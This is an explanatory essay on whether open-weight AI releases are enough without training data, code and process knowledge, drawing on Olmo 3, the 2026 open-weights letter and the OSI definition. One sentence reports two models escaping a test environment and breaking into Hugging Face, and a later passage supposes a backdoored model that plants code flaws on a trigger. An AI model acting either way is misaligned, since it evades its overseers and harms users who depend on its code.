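# Open Weights, Training Data, Software and Process Knowledge: Whether Releasing a Model's Weights Is Enough

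## What goes into a language model and what can be released

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on models that their makers keep on private servers and sell access to over the internet. Other developers, including Meta with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen, and DeepSeek, have released models that anyone can download. These are called open-weight models, after the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the model's architecture can run it.

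These developers usually withhold the text the model was trained on, some of the software, and much of the working knowledge used to make it. A smaller group releases those too, and argues that outsiders need more than the weights to study a model properly or build another. Some critics respond that the weights already give most people what they need, while others say that a few of the missing pieces are dangerous to release. The steps in making a model show what these pieces are.

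### How a developer makes a model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in building a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released in November 2025. Other developers follow broadly the same order, though the details vary a good deal.

Ai2 took most of its training text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, fragments and pages in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies removed two thirds of these, and removing near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. Classifier programs then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To decide how much of each to use, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their scores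 to predict which mixture would do best. The chosen mixture increased the share of science and software, and the best pages could appear up to seven times. Academic papers, computer code and encyclopaedia articles made up the rest of the training set. Software then split all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for a total of 5.93 trillion.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, turns this text into a model. A model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or, in everyday use, weights. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which all start as random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. For the larger model, it repeated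 this more than half a million times, with about 8 million tokens in each batch, on up to 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) for about 45 days. It periodically saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints prevent a crash from erasing all progress, and they let researchers see what the model could do at successive points in training.

Ai2 then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers, in a stage it calls midtraining. Final training on long documents allowed the model to process about 65,000 tokens at once. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but makes a poor assistant.

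Post-training turns the model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers. It then trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and shifts towards the better kind. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt (for example, by running the code the model wrote), and training makes the model more likely to repeat what earned a good mark. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 66.2% after imitation, 70.7% after training on pairs, and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for three more weeks, which raised the score to 78.1%.

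Developers test models throughout development because they need scores to choose between datasets or settings. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that evaluation took 10 to 20% of their computing budget while they were developing the post-training recipe on the smaller model. Scores are misleading when the training data contains the test questions, a problem called contamination, so the team also had to search its data for them.

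### The four ingredients

A developer can publish or withhold four things from this process separately.

The **weights** are the numbers learned in training. The **training data** is everything the model learned from, including web text and the example answers, preference pairs and practice problems used in post-training. The **software stack** is the set of programs that prepare the data and train, run and test the model.

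**Process knowledge** is knowledge of how to make training decisions, including experiments, failures and reasons as well as final settings. When Ai2 was choosing mathematics data for midtraining, for example, it tried 25 sources across 80 short training runs and kept five. Anyone who opens the dataset can see those five, but knowing which sources the team rejected and how they scored is process knowledge. Much process knowledge takes the form of ablations and scaling laws. An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a training recipe and holds the rest fixed to measure that part's effect. A scaling law is a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts how a larger run will perform.

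The table shows what someone can do with each ingredient if they have ordinary public software and some computing power but nothing else from the developer.

| Ingredient held alone | What the holder can do | What the holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, test its behaviour, examine its internal activity, train it further | Look up what it learned from, see its earlier states, rebuild it from scratch |
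| Training data | Search it for private details, copyrighted text or test questions; train a different model on it | Observe how the developer's own model behaves |
| Software stack | Look for errors in the code, train or run other models with it | Get a capable model without data and a large computing budget |
| Process knowledge | Plan a training run, skip known dead ends, estimate results in advance | Run anything, or check the developer's account against the model itself |

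Of the four components, only the weights are immediately useful, because the expensive training is already done. Data and software produce a model only after somebody pays for a training run. Process knowledge mostly makes that run cheaper or more likely to succeed.

### Releases that hold some ingredients and lack others

Most open-weight releases omit the data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, puts Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in this class. Lambert, who helped build the Olmo series and is no neutral party, keeps the term "open source" for releases that add training data and code, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. (Whether that is the right use of the term is a dispute of its own.)

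Many releases fall somewhere in between. Nvidia publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it. Meta released OPT in 2022 with its weights and the team's training logbook, which records some process knowledge, but without the full dataset. Alibaba released the post-trained weights of Qwen 3 32B but not the base model's weights.

Developers can also publish a model's recipe and code without its weights. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025), reports 64 training runs at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. The manuscript is dated December 2025 and went online in November 2026. It compares the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with three "linear" designs, whose computation per token does not grow with input length. Anyone can download the weights from the 16 Transformer runs. For the 48 linear runs, the recipes, code,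 scores and training curves are public but the weights are not, because only the Transformer weights were cleared for release.

One of the experiments shows the practical difference. Allen-Zhu asked each model for a birth year from earlier in its input, with 500 tokens of unrelated text in between. The Transformers answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time and the linear models between 72% and 98%. Readers can study those scores and the recipe behind them, but to test whether a differently worded question would change the linear models' results, they would have to train those models again. One run at 8 billion parameters costs roughly $100,000, and twelve of the 48 runs are that size.

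Data can also be released without weights. All 64 runs used Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from Nvidia, and Ai2 took some of its midtraining data from the same collection. The models that Nvidia trained on it for comparison are unavailable, so Allen-Zhu had to rely on the scores Nvidia reported.

### What Ai2 published with Olmo 3

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and a record of how its developer made it. Few such models exist at any size. Ai2's launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, names Marin, from Stanford, and Apertus, from Switzerland, as other fully open models. It also introduces the term "model flow" for every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency that goes into a model, all of which Ai2 thinks developers should share.

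Most of the release consists of datasets. In the names below, "Think" marks data for models that reason at length before they answer, and "Instruct" marks data for models that answer directly.

| Stage | Dataset | Amount used in training | Wider pool, also published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion tokens | 9.31 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens | 2.19 trillion tokens |
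| Long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens (7B model), 100 billion (32B model) | 639 billion tokens |
| Imitation of example answers | Dolci Think SFT | 2.27 million examples (7B), 2.25 million (32B) | |
| | Dolci Instruct SFT | 2.15 million examples | |
| Preference pairs | Dolci Think DPO | 200,000 prompts | |
| | Dolci Instruct DPO | 259,922 prompts | |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL | 104,869 prompts | |
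| | Dolci Instruct RL | 171,950 prompts | |

The pools include text that Ai2 left out of the final mixture, so anyone can filter or mix the text differently. Groups with little computing power can use smaller samples of about 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining. A separate family, RL-Zero, has its own datasets and lets researchers study reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

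Ai2 released the final models and the intermediate checkpoints from every stage of base training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, mentions "thousands of intermediate checkpoints." The released software includes the code for pretraining and post-training, the tools for removing duplicates and mixing data, the test suite, and the program that checks for contamination. The training logs are also public, and the technical report contains a lot of process knowledge, including failed attempts. According to the report, training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the cost of the research that produced the recipe.

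Even so, the record has gaps. According to a footnote in Ettinger and colleagues, the published training mixes are reconstructions of what the training program sampled, not a recording of it. Closed models also wrote some of the text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced worked reasoning for midtraining, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. Outsiders can read and reuse this material, but they cannot inspect the models that wrote it, and they could not regenerate it if OpenAI withdrew them. Some choices rested on taste, which a report can describe without teaching readers to apply it. The team picked certain checkpoints partly by what it calls "vibe tests", in which people asked the model questions and judged how the answers felt.

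### Compiled programs and source code

Advocates of fuller release often compare models to ordinary software. A programmer writes source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that a computer can run but people can barely decipher. In this comparison, the weights are the compiled program, and the data and training code are the source. So a developer who releases only the weights is like a company that gives away a program but keeps its source code private.

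The comparison relies on the principles of the free software movement, which gained a formal organisation, the Free Software Foundation, in 1985. Lambert lists its four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute it, and to share modified versions. Running and redistributing a program require only the compiled file and a licence that permits both, as DeepSeek's MIT licence does. Other open-weight licences are more restrictive. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold, and Llama's terms forbid certain uses. Studying and changing a program requires source code, so this is the freedom at stake when a developer withholds data. Olmo 3 extends permissive terms to the datasets and training materials as well as the models, according to InfoQ's *Olmo 3 Release Provides Full Transparency into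 Model Development and Training*.

Weights are far easier to change than a compiled program. Anyone with the file can continue training on new examples without the original data. DeepSeek made one of its reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen in this way. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open research on reinforcement learning all builds on models with undisclosed pretraining data. That is a fair scientific objection, but the research is also good evidence that models can be modified without that data. Weights also allow operations that have no counterpart in software, such as averaging. Ai2 ran midtraining twice for its larger model and averaged the two resulting sets of weights. The merged model scored 69.7 on a group of mathematics tests, compared with 66.8 and 65.4 for the two original models.

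Those two parents point to a second weakness in the comparison. A compiler given the same source code and settings will normally produce a program that does the same thing. Ai2's two midtraining runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices during training, yet one scored 1.4 points higher in mathematics and the other scored higher on code. Differences in settings can matter more. Allen-Zhu trained an 8-billion-parameter Transformer on the same data and number of tokens as Nvidia's own model, and it scored 2.5 points higher on average. So someone who retrains a model from published data and code should expect similar ability, but different weights and somewhat different behaviour. The match is likely to be closer the more of the process knowledge they have.

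Training a model also costs millions of dollars, whereas compiling a program is cheap, so the right to rebuild a model is worth little to most people who receive it. Source code lets a competent reader work out what a program will do, but nobody can read 5.93 trillion tokens of training data. Even someone who had read them would need the weights to find out how the model answers a particular question.

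## The case that open weights are enough

Most people who download a model want to run, adapt or test it, and the weights let them do all three. The best-known recent defence of open weights relies on this fact. The companies behind it were trying to stop the US government from restricting open-weight models. Nobody in that dispute was demanding training data, but most of the companies' arguments also apply to the question of whether weights are enough.

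### The July 2026 letter

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter campaign to that release.

Parts of the Trump administration already wanted to restrict Chinese models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* lists several earlier plans. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, in effect cutting off American access without a licence. Another would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic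 and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that within a week of the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla, responded on 24 July with an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that these sellers of closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft's copy of *Open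 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same date but lists 273 names.

Neither Anthropic nor Ai2 signed. EleutherAI did, although it also released Pythia's data and code. So signing shows that an organization opposes restrictions, but not that it thinks weights are enough.

### Access, competition, control and security

The argument from access is mostly about money. A start-up or university that downloads a model avoids the cost of training one. It can also run small specialised models for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from critics of American companies' use of Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on that use, after taking documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere,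 which makes the Cursor coding tool. Businesses use these models without their training data, and the committees concluded that they choose them because they are cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems.

Competition and customer control follow from the same freedom to copy. Several cloud companies can offer the same model, so customers can switch between them. A company can also keep its data on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. Dario Amodei, who set out Anthropic's position on 27 July, agreed with the signatories on access and control, and on competition "at least for some use cases".

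This control is incomplete because a customer who holds one version still depends on the developer for the next. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese developers' commercial terms are tightening, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that power is moving to the software around the model, which determines what an application can access, remember and do, and that the big laboratories are closing off that software.

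Security is the most contested of the four arguments. The signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside testers will find more faults than one company, and that closed models are not safe by default. The last point gained support that month when, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*, two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Krikorian adds that a company can revoke access only for its own customers.

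Amodei disputes two of the security claims. He thinks it is at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. He proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable finished models, open and closed, before release. Neither he nor the signatories propose requiring developers to publish their training data.

### What Washington did

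On 4 August, administration officials previewed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell's sources said officials were considering adding open-weight models later.

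Since then, the government has put pressure on Chinese developers rather than on open weights as a class. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no Entity List action and no general commercial ban by mid-October. Two proposals in Congress were narrower than a general ban. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using ten named Chinese developers' models or any models derived from them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

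The signatories have therefore got most of what they asked for, at least for American models. None of these measures, as reported, treats a model released with its training data differently from one released without it. The lobbying continues, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

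### What researchers do with weights

The letter contains assertions but no data. The best source of evidence is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a review from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines what researchers do with downloadable models that they could not do through a company's website or programming interface.

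They chose eight popular model families: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. For each family they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, and read them to see whether the work required the weights. Of 557 papers, 258 required them, or 242 if papers that appear under more than one family are counted once. The team then reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, found 137 that had used one, and sorted both sets by what the researchers did with the model.

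| Use | What the researcher does | Does it need weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Trains the model on more text to widen its general knowledge | Yes |
| Compression | Shrinks the model so that it runs more efficiently | Yes |
| Combination | Joins models together, or links text with images | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measures how well the model runs on particular hardware | Yes |
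| Modification | Changes parts of the model itself | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model for a particular task or subject | Mostly |
| Examination | Studies the model's internals to explain how it works | Mostly |
| Prompting | Sends inputs and studies the outputs | No |

Papers on closed models relied almost entirely on prompting. Some companies sell limited fine-tuning or a partial view of a model's internals, but Miller and colleagues judge this access too narrow for most research. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas nobody can repeat experiments on a closed model once the company retires it.

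This is strong evidence that weights are much more useful to researchers than access through a chat window. It is also decent evidence for the stronger view that weights are enough, because researchers wrote hundreds of papers using the model families in the sample, which generally came without training code or documented training data. Nearly 90% of the papers had an author at an academic institution, where few could have afforded to train such a model themselves.

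But the study could not have found much need for data. A researcher who wants to trace a behaviour to its source in the training text will pick a model whose text is public, such as Pythia or Olmo, and neither was in the sample. Miller and colleagues state that the research value of open data is outside their scope. They compare weights with paid access, and comparing weights alone with a full release would need a different set of papers.

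The table also complicates the safety argument. Most ordinary tests of whether a model is safe or well aligned need only prompting, the one use that doesn't require weights. Weights help with safety mainly by letting researchers examine and fine-tune the model.

### Whether a demand for data would reduce releases

Defenders of weights-only release also make the practical argument that demanding more could lead developers to release less. A developer willing to publish weights may have reasons to keep its data private, such as copyright risk. If governments, funders or customers accept only full releases as open, that developer may publish nothing, leaving the public without a useful model.

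Suppose ten developers would each release weights without data, but a funder insists on both. Two of them comply and four withdraw, so the public gains two datasets and loses four models. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the data is worth to outsiders and, above all, on how many developers withdraw. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find.

The limited evidence concerns companies' motives. Miller and colleagues note that companies limit outside access to closed models because they worry about intellectual property, competitiveness and revenue. The same worries would plausibly apply to a dataset that took years to assemble. Companies also approve releases piece by piece. An all-or-nothing standard would exclude a release like Allen-Zhu's, which includes weights from only some training runs.

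Requests for data don't threaten all developers equally, though. Nvidia sells chips and, as Zhou points out, profits when more people build on open models, datasets and tools, so it has less to lose than a company that sells access to models. The form of the demand also matters. Meta loses some prestige when a critic withholds the label "open source" from Llama, but a law that forbade it to release weights without data could end the releases. The deterrence argument is persuasive against such a law and fairly weak against criticism, or against a grant that pays developers extra for publishing more.

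### What outsiders can inspect

The signatories describe open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run". Licence terms aside, anyone can download, modify and run them. They can also inspect what a model does now, but mostly not how it came to do it.

Someone who holds the weights can ask the model a million questions without the developer watching or filtering the answers. They can record the model's internal activity while it answers, change some of the numbers, and see whether the answer changes. They can also fine-tune the model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from the newest model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing, which could be learned without Zhipu's training data.

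The weights don't show how a model acquired a behavior. If an open-weight model gives evasive answers about a political event, a researcher can measure how often it does so and in which languages, look for internal activity that accompanies the evasion, and train the model to stop. But the researcher can't establish whether the evasion came from web text, from example answers that the developer's staff wrote, or from the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The cause matters because a developer that taught the evasion on purpose may have taught the model to evade other subjects too, and a tester has to guess which ones.

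If a model does suspiciously well on a mathematics exam, anyone with the weights can reword the questions and see whether the score drops. A large drop suggests contamination, meaning that the questions were in the training data, but only a search of that data can confirm this.

The House report complicates the claim that inspection is enough. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning shows that access to the weights had not reassured the committees. It doesn't show that inspection fails, because it describes a possibility and weights permit much more than ordinary evaluations.

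A business choosing a model for customer service can reasonably rely on testing how the model behaves, but a regulator asking whether a fault will recur in the next version needs to know what caused it.

The letter blurs this difference by opening with a comparison to the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who shared source code that others could study. Critics reply that a developer who shares only weights offers just "open distribution". The signatories seem to recognise part of the gap, since they ask policymakers to invest in "shared training assets (datasets, tools, evaluation frameworks)". Such investment would help people build models, much as Nvidia's public web data helped Ai2 and Allen-Zhu. But shared datasets would not show what data Llama or Kimi was trained on, and the signatories do not ask the developers of those models to publish that.

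## The case for releasing every ingredient

James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), answered the companies' letter on 4 August 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he shares the signatories' dislike of restrictions but thinks they didn't go far enough. He says people who download a model can keep their data off someone else's servers, but they still can't see what went into the model or why it behaves as it does.

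### What Landay, Ai2 and Lambert ask for

Landay's standard is the top tier of the Model Openness Framework, the Linux Foundation's scheme for grading releases. As HAI applies it, a developer must release the code, tooling and training data along with the weights, and give outsiders a practical way to study, modify and contribute to the work. HAI will accept a "thoroughly documented, auditable account" in place of the data. This is a large exception, because outsiders could read a description of the dataset without being able to search it.

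Ai2 published its own position, *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), on 24 July, the same day as the letter. It credits open weights with giving organisations more choice and making them less dependent on any one supplier, but argues that researchers also need the data, code, checkpoints, evaluations and training process to reproduce results and assess safety claims. Ai2 says trust should come from independent scrutiny of the evidence, not only from the developer's assurances. To show that this works, it cites outside studies that used Olmo's data and checkpoints, on subjects from clinical bias to leaked test questions.

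Lambert's version began in July 2025, when he used his newsletter to propose building a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1 within two years, at a cost of $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* includes training logs and "decision making" in its definition of fully open, so Lambert was asking for process knowledge as well as files. A month later the plan became ATOM, short for American Truly Open Models. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* calls for at least one American laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading GPUs. It describes releasing data, code and checkpoints as "the best outcome" but does not require it, which is less openness than the name suggests.

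*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from the Marin project, whose developers have published everything needed to reproduce it. Snowball roughly matches gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and trails open-weight models of similar size by nine to fifteen months. Lambert wanted fully open models in 2027 with the abilities of 2025, so Snowball is about on schedule for its size, though it is much smaller than the models of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more that ATOM aimed for.

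Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026 and still prefers releasing the full recipe. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, from August, compares the recipe to an operating system that any company can modify and run to produce new models, whereas a set of weights is more like one version of a program. But he sees interest in training whole models falling, because most people now fine-tune finished ones. He thinks open models will most likely fill specialised niches while closed models keep the most valuable markets. By mid-November he was defending open models of every kind. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, warned that Nvidia's generous funding would very likely end after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that losing open models would concentrate power, reduce safety research and stifle innovation.

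All of these advocates would benefit if others took their advice. Landay wants universities to build leading models, Ai2 wants smaller research institutions to be able to build them, and Lambert hoped to build them at Ai2.

### Science and concentrated power

Landay says that open source lets people trust a model, improve it and build on it, and that it prevents a few firms from controlling the technology. These are separate arguments about scrutiny, scientific progress and power, and each depends on releasing different ingredients.

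The scientific argument is that AI advances when many people can take apart and extend one another's work. Landay cites the Transformer, attention and mixture-of-experts routing, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. These ideas spread mainly through published methods, so they support releasing code and process knowledge more than datasets. But another of Landay's examples, studying how training text shapes a model's cultural assumptions, does require the text itself. He also wants outsiders to test new architectures at large scale, which they can do with any good dataset, as Allen-Zhu did with Nvidia's.

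So science needs some fully open models good enough to be worth studying. They don't have to be the best models, and not every developer has to release everything. Lambert told Turing Post that open models would drive the next ten years of AI research, even though he doesn't expect them to catch up with closed ones.

Post-training data may be the scarcest ingredient. Hall (2026) notes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that web archives, Wikipedia and public code gave everyone a stock of pretraining text. Post-training uses tasks instead of documents, and no comparable public stock of tasks exists. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert judged in June 2026 that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind.

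The argument about power comes from the fear that a few firms will decide who gets access to AI, at what price and with whose values. Landay cites the Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, which he sees as an early sign of governments using access as a bargaining chip. Releasing the weights alone addresses much of this concern, because no order can recall downloaded copies. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the safety researcher Stephen Casper says open weights spread power and enable a great deal of safety research.

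The other ingredients matter to anyone who wants a model's successor without waiting for the developer to release it. Landay thinks that releasing models only for download replaces one set of closed laboratories with another. With the data, code and process knowledge, a company could train the successor itself if it could pay for the computing. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) therefore asks for a research commons with the resources to compete, and rejects "openness at all costs".

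Most of Landay's own remedies don't depend on training data. He wants AI that people can run on their own machines, which requires the weights. He wants customers to be able to move their history between services, which involves the customers' data, not the developer's. He also wants outsiders to be able to verify who built an agent, whose interests it serves and what it does, and the training data may well be relevant to that.

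### The argument from scrutiny

Neither Landay nor Ai2 sets out the argument for scrutiny formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its training.
2. People cannot read that training from the weights.
3. A safety claim deserves trust only if outsiders can check the evidence for it.
4. Therefore developers should make their training materials public.

Every stage of training shapes a model's behaviour. A developer could publish all its web text and still withhold the example answers and rewards that taught the model to refuse or to flatter. Even with the complete materials, some behaviour depends on chance, as Ai2's two midtraining runs showed. A customer-service bot's behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools a company adds, which aren't in any training dataset.

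It is mostly true that a model's weights don't reveal what it was trained on. Models sometimes repeat training passages word for word, especially passages that appeared many times in the data. Someone with the weights can therefore recover fragments and occasionally show that a particular book or private record was included. But a model may also have learned from documents it never repeats, so extraction can help someone investigate a suspected breach but provides very little assurance that the data contained nothing harmful.

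Whether a safety claim needs evidence from the training data depends on the claim.

| Safety claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Access to the model, preferably the weights, so that nobody can filter or alter the test |
| The refusals survive further training | The weights |
| The developer removed certain material before training | The data, and some assurance that it is complete |
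| A fault came from post-training and not from web text | The data and checkpoints, and often a new training run |
| The model has no hidden harmful behaviour | Weights and data both help, but neither can prove it |

Testing the model can settle most claims about what it will do in ordinary use, so for those claims the argument doesn't justify requiring anyone to release data. The argument is much stronger for claims about how the developer made the model, such as what was filtered out of the training data.

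### Confidential access for auditors

Even when outsiders do need the data, the premises require only that they can check the evidence, which a developer could allow without publishing it.

If a developer says it removed instructions for making pathogens from its training text, an auditor could search the dataset on the developer's own machines, compare it with the training logs, and publish the findings without releasing the data, including any private details or copyrighted books. The same method would work for closed models, whose makers are unlikely to publish anything. A regulator with legal powers could also demand the original files, whereas people who download a dataset usually have to trust the developer's claim that it is complete. Something like this could meet Landay's own standard, which allows for an auditable account of the data.

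The best reply is that chosen auditors cannot replace open replication. When he left Ai2, Lambert wrote that it "could never answer all the interesting questions" about its own models, and that publishing the recipes let countless researchers ask very specific ones. An auditor hired for a few weeks is even less likely to cover them. Auditors look for the problems on their list and may miss a serious fault that nobody thought to include. Ai2 adds that other researchers can reproduce and extend findings made with open materials. After a confidential audit, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and the developer may have chosen and paid the auditor.

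A regulator could fix some of this by appointing the auditors, giving rival teams access, and letting outside researchers submit questions. A sceptic still couldn't rerun the analysis, but few sceptics could afford to rebuild a model anyway. In practice, the advantage of publication is that many people can search the data and repeat small parts of the training, which helps to find faults nobody has anticipated. For checking a specific claim about one model, a well-run audit looks adequate, and developers would probably accept it more readily than publication.

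Researchers also can't learn much about one model by scrutinizing another. They can search Olmo's data to learn how leaked test questions inflate scores in general, but not to learn whether Moonshot's data for Kimi K3 contained any. A fully open American model would therefore satisfy the scientific argument for everyone, but the scrutiny argument only for people who use it. At present, those people would have to accept a model that is months behind.

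### Companies that avoid Chinese models

Lambert gives an example of developers losing customers because their training data is closed. His *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Interconnects, May 2025) claimed that a surprising number of Western companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, where the weights cannot send anything back to China. Lambert admitted that this was hearsay from inside the industry. The companies worried about security holes in code that the models write and, more vaguely, about Chinese values influencing their business. They had no evidence of tampering but also no proof of its absence, and Lambert argued that the Chinese developers could never fully convince them without releasing the training data. Willison (2025), commenting on the post, called closed training data "the root problem".

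Open data would settle less of this than it seems, because companies can already test models for political influence without it. Lambert cites SpeechMap.AI, a public project that records which sensitive questions models refuse. The project found that Chinese models evade many questions about China, yet DeepSeek's chat model appeared among the most permissive overall. Testing without the training data also showed that when Microsoft retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its censorship, the new version refused more questions about American politics than any other model in the DeepSeek V3 family.

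Hidden flaws in code are a harder problem. A model might write safe code in every test and insert a weakness only when its input contains a rare cue, such as one company's name. A search of the training data could turn up the examples that taught it to do so. But a few such examples among trillions of tokens might look like ordinary bad code, and the model could instead learn the habit from rewards in reinforcement learning, without any suspicious text. A buyer who thinks the developer would plant a flaw has little reason to believe the developer published the whole dataset. Retraining the model on the published data wouldn't resolve the doubt, because the new weights would differ somewhat from the released ones even if the developer were honest.

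Lambert soon made a similar point in the July 2025 Interconnects post. He wrote that there will "never be proof" that Chinese models cannot leave vulnerabilities in code, and that the remedy was different incentives and different pretrained models. His two statements are consistent if open data is necessary but not sufficient to reassure these companies. It may not even be necessary. He expected the companies' caution to benefit Western models including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's, whose developers generally keep their training data private too, so a company that would accept Phi but not Qwen is judging the models by who made them.

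Many American companies have stopped worrying, or have decided that the savings are worth it. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* says start-ups are enthusiastic about Chinese models, and reports that Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, dropped Claude Sonnet for the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. More cautious buyers now have an American option in Ergo, an open-weight model about six months behind the best closed ones, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about long-term dependence on China.

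## Whether open source AI requires the training data itself

Landay and Lambert use "open source" only for releases that include much more than weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open source software since the late 1990s, agrees that weights alone are not enough. But its definition of open source AI, adopted in October 2024, doesn't require developers to publish their training data. Some of the OSI's oldest allies in the free software movement say that without the data nobody really has the freedom to study or modify a model.

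### What the OSI requires

For ordinary software, the OSI protects the four freedoms by requiring source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Its AI definition specifies a three-part equivalent for machine-learning systems.

- **Parameters.** The developer releases the weights on terms the OSI approves. Checkpoints are an optional extra.
- **Code.** The developer releases everything used to filter the data and to train, test and run the model, including the settings, under OSI-approved licences.
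- **Data information.** The developer describes the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The description covers where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also lists the public data and any data that third parties supply, with where to get each, even if they charge for it.

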